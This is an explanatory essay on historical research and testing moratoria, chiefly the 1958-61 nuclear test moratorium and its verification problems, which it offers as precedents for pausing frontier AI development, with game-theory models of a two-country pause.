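# Research and testing moratoria in biology and nuclear weapons as precedents for an AI pause

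## What a moratorium is and which cases are compared

A moratorium is a temporary stop to an activity that the people doing the work agree to or a government declares, and that everyone involved expects to review later. Several have covered dangerous research. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961. Molecular biologists held back some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975. The US government paused funding for certain virus experiments from 2014 to 2017. Since 2015, scientists have called for a moratorium on edits to human DNA that children would inherit. Both supporters and opponents of pausing the most capable AI models have cited these cases as precedents since 2023.

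### Moratoria, bans, treaties and funding pauses

People use the word "moratorium" loosely, which causes some of the disagreement about precedents. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, such as testing or producing a weapon. It binds the state politically but not legally, and the state can revoke it at any time. It seldom comes with inspections, because a state usually declares it alone. *New governance mechanisms and international human rights law*, a study of governments that suspend their own laws, adds that the purpose of a moratorium is to allow time to look for alternatives when people disagree too deeply to settle on a common standard.

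A ban has no planned end. For example, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the research that officials consider most dangerous and sets no date for lifting the prohibition. This is narrower than a ban on the research itself. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, the policy currently covers only federally supported work, and officials have yet to decide what to do about private laboratories.

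A treaty legally binds states only after enough of them have consented for it to enter into force. *International Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Law* explains that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which would outlaw every nuclear test explosion, lists by name the states that must consent. Some of them have not, so the treaty is not in force, and Cleobury argues that this makes the nuclear powers' voluntary moratoria more important. A moratorium can prepare the way for a treaty, but it does not always do so. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have all declared that they will make no more material for nuclear warheads, but China and Pakistan still have not entered talks on a treaty.

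In a funding pause, a government stops paying for a kind of research but does not ban it. In October 2014 the U.S. government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It could only encourage researchers it did not fund to stop voluntarily. A month later, the U.S. government (2014) explained in a list of questions and answers that work under federal contracts had stopped, while scientists already holding federal grants had only been asked to pause. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* nonetheless called this arrangement a moratorium.

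A call for a pause becomes a moratorium when the people doing the work stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 30,000 signatures, but the letter did not oblige developers to do anything. The recombinant DNA moratorium also began as an open letter, from a group around the biochemist Paul Berg, and scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

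### What the work is for

A nuclear test is an explosion that weapon designers set off to learn whether a device works and how powerful it is. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union used tests to develop more powerful weapons. Open-air tests also spread radioactive fallout, which turned much of the public against them.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a small loop of DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and the genes worked there. The technique promised to be very useful in biology, but some scientists feared it might also turn a harmless microbe into one that caused disease, even cancer.

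In its broad official sense, gain-of-function research is any research that gives a biological agent a new or stronger activity. The public debate is about the small share of experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Researchers do these experiments to learn which mutations would make a natural virus more dangerous, so that health agencies can watch for them and prepare vaccines. The objection is that the experiments can themselves create a dangerous virus in the laboratory.

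Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy. The child carries the change in all or nearly all cells and can pass it on. Editing a patient's blood cells to treat a disease is not heritable, because the patient cannot pass the change on to children.

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs better fit the data or feedback. This takes compute, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. Laboratories also use the same chips to serve customers and do safety research, so busy chips are not in themselves evidence of a training run.

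### The fear of stopping alone

Whoever stops gives up something, such as a better warhead, credit for a discovery or a lead in the market. How much they lose depends on whether the others stop too. Gan quantifies this problem for two countries deciding whether to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There are four possible outcomes, since both countries, neither, or either one alone may pause. The same four would describe two nuclear powers deciding whether to test.

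| | Country B pauses | Country B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **Country A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

The figures assume that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that the two split control equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan offers these values as an illustration, not as estimates, and says that no evidence guides the ones for survival and control. The result depends on the ranking of the outcomes.

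A does better by advancing than by pausing, whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). B reasons the same way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether real races have this ranking is disputed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state that took the dangers seriously would want to hold back as long as its rival did, and would race only out of fear that the rival was racing. A small change to the numbers in Gan's formula turns one game into the other. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone rises from 20 to 35 percent and nothing else changes, advancing alone is worth 2.45, slightly less than pausing together.

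Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, state the dividing line in general terms. Let *A* be the value of getting there first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *x* be the chance, below one half, that a careful country still beats a hasty one, and *c* the cost to both of hasty development. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

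(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

that is, when the expected gain from hurrying exceeds the added danger. When the danger is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual haste stays stable too, since a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry as well. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar place with a model that allows one country to be ahead. They think the room for a stable moratorium on superintelligence looks limited at present, but that it widens as governments come to fear losing control of the technology.

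These are beliefs about payoffs, and people in the same government can disagree about them. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, as judging that the United States would be at greater risk without a test ban than with one. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, maintained in April 1963 that only energetic testing could keep American weapons superior.

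### What changes the payoffs

Verification makes cheating less attractive. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own programme, and both countries fall back to the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because restarting yields 1.0, while waiting yields 0.6. If *q* is the chance of timely discovery, a secret advance is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, and it stops being worthwhile once *q* passes about 32 percent. That threshold is surprisingly low, but at that level a country that cheats still succeeds about two times in three.

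Each country gains 1.5 by moving from a race to a joint pause, so neither will monitor the other if doing so would lower its payoff by more than that. Coe and Vaynman, whose work on arms control Gan discusses, point out that the openness that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses, a drawback the model leaves out. In the test-ban talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev similarly did not want foreign inspectors to see how weak his position was.

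If a pause is short enough to end before a secret programme could catch up, the country that kept its word resumes while still ahead, and the cheat cannot get the payoff of 3.2. In Gan's example, long pauses get harder to maintain because computing capacity keeps growing while the models do not improve. A rival six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch a paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Less time to respond means more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Cooperation would last through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. Cleobury raises the same worry about nuclear moratoria, without figures, and says other countries would notice a test but might well miss a state secretly preparing for one.

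Abraham and colleagues point out that players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If the players do not know which round is the last, the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation, provided they care enough about the future. This favours a moratorium with short, renewable terms over one with a single fixed end date, after which everyone expects a race.

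An outside authority can change the payoffs by penalizing any player that advances. With Gan's numbers, any penalty above 0.7 makes pausing the better choice whatever the other player does, so neither needs to trust the other. Laboratories often have such an authority over them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold funding from a laboratory that ignored its rules. Washington and Moscow had no such authority over them, so each had to rely on watching the other and being ready to resume testing.

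### The four cases

| Case | Dates | Who declared the pause | What was paused | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, each for itself | All nuclear test explosions | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists, in an open letter | The experiments they thought most hazardous | The Asilomar conference let work proceed under strict safety rules; NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976 |
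| Gain-of-function research | 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017 | The US government, as a funder | New federal money for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | A new system for reviewing projects before funding them |
| Heritable genome editing | Calls since 2015 | Nobody with authority over all countries | Nothing by global agreement; the calls concern pregnancies from edited eggs, sperm or embryos | Not applicable |

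The genome-editing row differs from the others. Governments have never formally agreed a global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, but many countries ban it in their own laws, and scientists have widely kept to a norm against it, with one notorious breach in China in 2018. Anyone who cites this case as a successful moratorium is therefore relying on the effect of those laws and that norm.

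Two of the pauses lasted much longer than first intended. President Eisenhower offered in August 1958 to stop nuclear testing for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the halt lasted 34 months. US officials expected to finish their review of gain-of-function research within 12 months, but NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) came more than three years after the pause began. The announced length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to its actual length, which matters if the risk of cheating grows with time.

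Comparing the cases requires asking the same questions of each. How did the parties agree to stop, and who was not part of the agreement? What did the moratorium cover, and what related work could continue? What enforced it, if anything: inspectors, a funder, the law, or the opinion of colleagues? How long did it last? Did it end because someone had written rules to replace it, or because one party withdrew?

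## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

### Fallout and the first proposals

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, when the testers had expected about 8. Fallout spread for hundreds of miles, forcing the evacuation of inhabited atolls and reaching the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom later died. That year Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called on the nuclear powers to sign an agreement to stop testing. They ignored him, according to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, part of sakharov.space's online biography of the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, counts 16 tests worldwide in 1954 and 55 in 1957.

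Eisenhower saw the appeal of a test moratorium as early as May 1954, when he complained at a meeting that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought that accepting a moratorium would put pressure on the Russians. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, and the Pentagon answered that only testing would keep the United States ahead. According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule the AEC, and no moratorium began for another four years.

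On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union became the first nuclear power to announce that it was stopping its tests, and it called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series, while the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that Moscow had put the promise "in bold headlines" and the right to test again "in small type". His complaint was reasonable, because the halt barely affected Soviet testing in its first few months. The State Department's intelligence chief later observed, in the *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, that the Soviet Union usually tested in August and the autumn.

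*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, calls it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed to freeze weapons development when its own weapons were less advanced. State Department officials offered a plausible explanation at the time, in a letter that Burr and Montford summarize. They thought a test ban would help Moscow keep other countries from developing the bomb while giving up little itself, and would help it resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons.

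Officials in Washington disagreed about who would gain from a test ban. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March 1958 that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon. The Pentagon expected a ban to hurt the United States unless it came with inspection and wider disarmament. Eisenhower let the spring test series go ahead and told the Atomic Energy Commission to add tests to it, since he might announce a pause afterwards.

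Eisenhower agreed with Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to have scientists work out whether anyone could police a test ban. The scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 as the Conference of Experts. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

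That persuaded Eisenhower to support a suspension. The State Department had argued, in a paper published by the Office of the Historian, that a suspension would take away a Soviet propaganda advantage and could preserve the American lead in weapons. Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, who had until recently run the AEC, that the AEC's position offered nothing except an endless arms race. Macmillan wanted American weapon design information in return for his support, and Eisenhower agreed to provide it.

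On 22 August, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower said American negotiators would be ready to begin talks by 31 October. The United States would withhold tests for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would then be willing to renew the suspension a year at a time if the inspection system was working and progress on other arms control was satisfactory. Britain made a similar offer.

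### The rush before the deadline

Eisenhower named a date ten weeks ahead, which gave all three governments a reason to test while they could. The United States held a second series that autumn, and Britain tested too. The Soviet Union considered that Western testing had released it from its March promise, and it resumed testing on 30 September. McDonnell counts 17 Soviet tests before the end of October, or about one every two days. The Arms Control Association's figures show how the rush compares with the years around it.

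| Tests by | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All four | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more than twice as many tests in 1958 as in 1957. The number of tests had been rising for years, so the deadline explains only part of the increase, but both governments were clearly trying to get results before the moratorium began.

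The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". In private he was unimpressed by what the rush had achieved, remarking that there had been "more testing than thinking". The Soviet Union stopped after the 3 November test, and the moratorium dates from then.

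### Parallel promises

The three governments never signed or agreed on a text, so the moratorium had no shared definition of a test and no common end date. No one specified a penalty for testing, and there were no inspectors because diplomats in Geneva were still trying to negotiate inspection. In a history archived by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the US Energy Department later described the American part as a "unilateral testing moratorium", entered into with an understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain from testing.

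Washington was offering to halt testing for a year, renewable if inspection and disarmament went well. Four days before the talks opened, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Chinese ambassador that Moscow firmly opposed a one-year halt and wanted all testing to stop permanently, according to a cable in the Wilson Center's *[Andrei] Gromyko Discussed the Issue of Stopping Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1958).

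The moratorium held mostly because each side expected that if it tested first, it would take the blame and the other side would then test too. In April 1961, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, reasoning that exposure would do it too much political damage. Fear of blame protected the moratorium only as long as both governments cared more about their reputations than about the results of new tests. It also encouraged each to look for a way of making the other test first.

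### Extensions, France and the U-2

The one-year American suspension of testing was due to end on 31 October 1959. In August the State Department extended it to the end of December to avoid cutting the Geneva talks short. Two days later the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers resumed, according to a New Zealand newspaper report (*Atom Tests*, Papers Past). Britain undertook not to test as long as useful discussions continued at Geneva, the Federation of American Scientists reported that autumn. Of the three promises, only the American one had an expiry date, and the other two were conditional.

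By then many officials in Washington wanted to end the moratorium. New seismic data had convinced them that underground tests were harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought, and the Soviet delegation would not accept the extra inspections they asked for. Douglas Dillon of the State Department warned in October that if the talks dragged past December, the Soviet Union would in practice have a test ban without controls. The debate also became public. In Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*, New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, argued that the country must not fall behind and could test underground. John McCone, the AEC's new chairman, would accept extensions of only a week at a time.

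The United States kept the pause going for diplomatic reasons. When Vice President Nixon met cabinet officials in December 1959, he observed that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests after a goodwill tour, with a summit and a visit to Russia ahead. Eisenhower settled on a compromise in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). He let the suspension lapse on 31 December and declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. For the last 20 of the moratorium's 34 months, the United States was therefore formally committed only to giving notice before it resumed testing.

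France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960 and carried out two more tests that year. The Soviet pledge of 1959 had mentioned "the Western Powers", and France was an ally of the United States and Britain, so Moscow could have cited the French tests as a reason to resume its own. It did not, which suggests that in 1960 it still wanted the pause to continue.

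That spring the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones and put a temporary moratorium on those. The length of that moratorium and the number of inspections were unresolved, and the leaders were to discuss both at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. Diplomats kept meeting in Geneva, but a treaty was now much less likely.

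The moratorium nonetheless survived a change of president. As a candidate in March 1960, John F. Kennedy had written to Eisenhower promising to honour any extension that ran past the end of Eisenhower's term. Once in office, he resisted pressure from the Pentagon and the AEC to resume testing for several months. In June 1961 he met Khrushchev in Vienna, where they talked mainly about West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany from which Khrushchev was threatening to shut out the Western powers. On the test ban, Khrushchev refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Kennedy later told congressional leaders that the main question was how to break off the test-ban talks so that the Soviet Union would seem responsible.

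### Two governments prepare to resume

Declassified papers show that by July 1961 both governments were planning to leave the moratorium. A panel chaired by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent technical need for new American tests and thought the United States would keep some of its lead without them for some time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked the report. McNamara recommended preparing to resume because he feared the consequences if only the Soviet Union was testing. In late July Kennedy decided to prepare for tests no earlier than 1962, and in early August he told his advisers that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon". He delayed because of world opinion. McDonnell also quotes a State Department message from June in which an official proposed neither admitting nor denying any new American tests. That would be hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's promise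 to give notice before resuming.

Khrushchev was closer to resuming tests. On 21 June he told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume as soon as the United States did. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), he called the nuclear scientists to the Kremlin on 10 July and announced that Soviet tests would begin in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note objecting that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons and damage the disarmament talks. At dinner, Khrushchev lectured him in front of the other guests and said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

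In his memoirs, Khrushchev claimed that the scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing. Wellerstein adds that Khrushchev wanted to look tough to Kennedy, whom he thought weak, and that he had few missiles able to reach the United States. The Soviet Union also had much less testing experience, with 83 tests through 1958 compared with 194 American ones, according to totals of the Arms Control Association's yearly figures. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations made a similar comparison to an American colleague in September 1961, though he put both numbers lower.

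The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (7 September 1961) assesses the Soviet motives. CIA analysts thought the most urgent technical reason was probably the need for missile-defence warheads, followed by lighter weapons and weapons that used less nuclear material. These needs had been building up for years. The analysts saw Berlin as the political reason, because the West had stood firm despite earlier Soviet displays of strength and testing was a more forceful display. They also believed that in early 1961 Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. By July or August that no longer looked likely, so Soviet leaders had to decide whether to resume testing without waiting for the United States.

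The main evidence of secret preparation is the same estimate's judgment that the Soviet Union had been getting its test sites ready "for many months" in case it decided to use them. The estimate dates the decision itself to late July, a little later than the Kremlin meeting would suggest.

The United States had done much less. According to notes from AEC files, also archived by ICAAD, there was no budget for test readiness in Nevada between June 1960 and early 1961. The only money there went to research on detecting other countries' tests.

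### How it ended

The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would test again. It blamed the United States, which it said was about to start underground tests, and mentioned designs for bombs of up to 100 megatons. American officials had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels and were already drafting a reply, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The White House condemned the decision about two hours later. The next day, in the *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961), it called the announcement "atomic blackmail".

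The first Soviet test came on 1 September. Two days later, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests without requiring inspectors. On 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. He was not sure the decision was right. "What choice did we have?" he asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, adding that the Soviets had "spit in our eye three times".

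The first American test followed on 15 September and yielded 2.6 kilotons, which disappointed Kennedy because he had wanted a bigger explosion than the first Soviet one. McDonnell cites historians who judge that the series had little scientific value because the testers had prepared it at short notice with poor instruments.

The Soviet series was much larger. The Soviet Union conducted 59 tests in 1961, all in the last four months of the year, compared with 34 in all of 1958. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons, which Wellerstein estimates is about a tenth of the combined yield of all nuclear tests ever conducted.

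Kennedy put off testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. He went ahead because American and British experts had told him and Macmillan that the United States still had the overall advantage but could lose it in two or three years without atmospheric tests. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than three times as many as in 1957.

### Failure, or a useful delay?

Many American officials concluded that they had trusted an unverified promise while the Soviet Union prepared to break it. In October 1961 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the secretary of state to oppose another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. The following month the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests and no inspections.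 The collapse of the earlier moratorium had left another unverified pause with little chance of acceptance, and the United States and Britain turned the proposal down.

This reading has some merit, since the Soviet Union probably could not have carried out 59 tests in four months without doing much of the design and site work during the pause. But secret preparation broke no promise, because each government had pledged only not to carry out nuclear explosions. Most of the work on the largest bomb in the series also came late. Its designers built it in under four months after the July meeting, reusing a casing left over from 1956.

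Inspection might not have helped much, either. The system under discussion in Geneva was meant to detect secret explosions. It might well have missed preparations at a test site, and it could not have stopped a government from announcing that it was leaving the moratorium. The United States would have been better protected against a sudden withdrawal by staying ready to test, although readiness on both sides also makes a moratorium easier to leave.

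The military damage looks limited in hindsight. In mid-1962, after the large Soviet series, McNamara still believed that the United States was ahead in smaller, high-yield weapons and that a complete test ban would probably favour it.

The moratorium can also be read more favourably. For 34 months the three powers set off no nuclear explosions of military size (Eisenhower approved some tiny experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT) and added no new fallout to the air. The moratorium survived the downing of the U-2, a failed summit and a presidential transition. It also gave the negotiators time to find out what they could agree on. In April 1959 the United States first suggested banning only atmospheric tests, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned those as well as tests in space and under water.

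However, the moratorium's role in bringing about the treaty is easily overstated. Two years of very heavy testing and the Cuban missile crisis came between them, and both sides were keener to make progress after the crisis. Burr and Montford also stress Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963. The table lists 368 tests from 1958 to 1962, or about 74 a year, compared with 55 in 1957. Testing increased sharply both before and after the pause, so the pause seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them. The comparison with 1957 may be unfair, since testing had been growing fast and might have grown further without a pause.

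McDonnell classes the moratorium as a success that turned into a failure, and attributes both outcomes to the same three factors. In 1958 American experts disagreed about which side a pause would favour, leaders in both countries were thinking about a long-term ban, and scientists expected cheating to be hard to hide. By the spring of 1961 all three had changed. Officials feared that secret Soviet tests would erode the American position, they had stopped believing in a treaty, and each side was trying to blame the other. McDonnell considers the loss of confidence in detection arguably the most important change.

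McDonnell's factors explain why there was no comprehensive treaty better than they explain why testing resumed when it did. Eisenhower received the discouraging seismic data in January 1959, two months into the moratorium, which lasted another 32 months. The factors also mostly describe American thinking, but it was the Soviet Union that left. As far as the documents show, it left because it was behind in weapons and was confronting the West over Berlin. McDonnell advises future negotiators to keep talks of this kind separate from other disputes, but Kennedy had no obvious way to do so in the summer of 1961, when Khrushchev was using the tests to pressure the West over Berlin.

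## Why verification failed and a partial treaty followed

The negotiators in Geneva wanted a treaty against all nuclear tests, but after five years their governments settled for one that did not cover underground tests. Explosions in the open air are easy to detect from abroad. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first blast almost at once. An underground explosion produces seismic waves that look much like those of an earthquake. American officials overestimated how hard it was to tell the two apart, and this difficulty only partly explains why the talks failed.

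### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Monitors have to detect a tremor, locate it and then work out what caused it, which is the hardest part. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward equally in all directions, so it mostly produces P waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This mostly produces shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, but also makes stronger surface waves than an explosion does.

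The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how seismologists use these differences. They start with location and depth. The deepest nuclear explosions up to then had been about 2.5 kilometres underground, so a tremor deeper than 15 kilometres is almost certainly an earthquake. Location and depth are enough to classify over 90 percent of tremors in the Soviet Union.

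For the rest, seismologists can look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion first pushes the ground away from itself in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. A clear pull at any station therefore shows that the tremor was an earthquake. Pushes at every station don't prove that it was an explosion, because an earthquake may have pulled only where there was no station. Wind, waves and traffic often hide the first movement of small tremors.

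A more reliable method compares P waves with surface waves, since an earthquake makes larger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong P waves. However, a small explosion's surface waves may be too weak to record at a distance. Seismologists began large-scale research on these problems only in 1959, and some of their early ideas failed. For example, they had expected explosions to produce hardly any shear waves, but found in the early 1960s that some produce strong ones.

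### The Geneva network and the new data

The network that the Conference of Experts proposed in 1958 would have had 160 to 170 stations on land and about 10 on ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The land stations would have been between 1,000 and more than 3,500 kilometres apart. The experts' target of five kilotons for underground tests was ambitious, because the American detection system of the period could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear, as a National Security Council official reported in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

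The experts knew that their network would leave some tremors unexplained. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they thought these might lead to as many as 100 requests for inspection a year, even if inspectors ignored everything below five kilotons. They had extrapolated their estimates for underground tests from only one explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957.

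The United States held several more underground tests in the autumn of 1958 as part of the Hardtack II series. Air Force analysts concluded from the data that explosions would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that far more earthquakes matched a small explosion in size. The US government announced the main conclusions on 5 January 1959. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion and refused to reopen the technical questions. On 12 January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a White House meeting that the change would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith".

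The Soviet delegation was right to doubt the numbers. As Burr and Montford explain, the analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Meanwhile, the error shaped policy. In July 1959 the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that inspectors would have to visit the sites of about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year, or they would have almost no chance of detecting even one in a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

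### Muffled explosions

Kistiakowsky also warned the president about decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle it. A bomb packed tightly in rock melts and crushes the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls spring back without permanent damage. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had worked out the theory. In his briefing, Kistiakowsky said decoupling could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one.

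A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher found no flaw in the theory that a large hole could muffle a nuclear explosion, but doubted that anyone would use the method. Muffling a 10-kiloton explosion would require a hole of about a million cubic metres. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private and denied it in public sessions.

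Later experiments gave lower figures. In 1966 the United States set off 0.38 kilotons in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 72 times weaker than normal, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. That cavity was too small to muffle the explosion fully, so the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Seismologists now use a factor of about 70 for full decoupling, but no one is known to have achieved it with an explosion of one kiloton or more.

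### A worked example

Suppose that the Soviet Union had secretly tested a five-kiloton bomb. Seismologists measure the strength of P waves as a magnitude, *m*, on a scale where one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves. For ordinary explosions at the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, the National Research Council gives the relation

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the magnitude is about 5.0. A cavity that makes the waves 70 times smaller lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85, which leaves 3.1. This agrees with the council's own estimates for fully muffled explosions at Azgir, which are 2.4 for one kiloton and 3.4 for ten.

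The Office of Technology Assessment uses a similar formula for *N*, the number of earthquakes a year worldwide at or above a given magnitude:

log₁₀ *N* = 7.47 − 0.9 *m*.

At magnitude 3.1, *N* is about 48,000 earthquakes. Roughly 7 percent, or 3,350, occur in the Soviet Union and off its coast, and a third of those, about 1,100, occur under Soviet land.

| How the five-kiloton bomb explodes | Magnitude | Earthquakes a year at least that strong under Soviet land |
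|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | 5.0 | 22 |
| In a cavity, with the measured factor of 70 | 3.1 | 1,100 |
| In a cavity, with the factor of 200 feared in 1959 | 2.7 | 2,600 |

About 470 earthquakes a year under Soviet land have magnitudes between 3.0 and 3.2. These are within 0.1 of the muffled test's magnitude, which is about as precisely as a good station can measure. If location and depth rule out 90 percent of the 3,350 Soviet earthquakes, monitors would have about 335 left to investigate. For the unmuffled test, the same calculation leaves six or seven.

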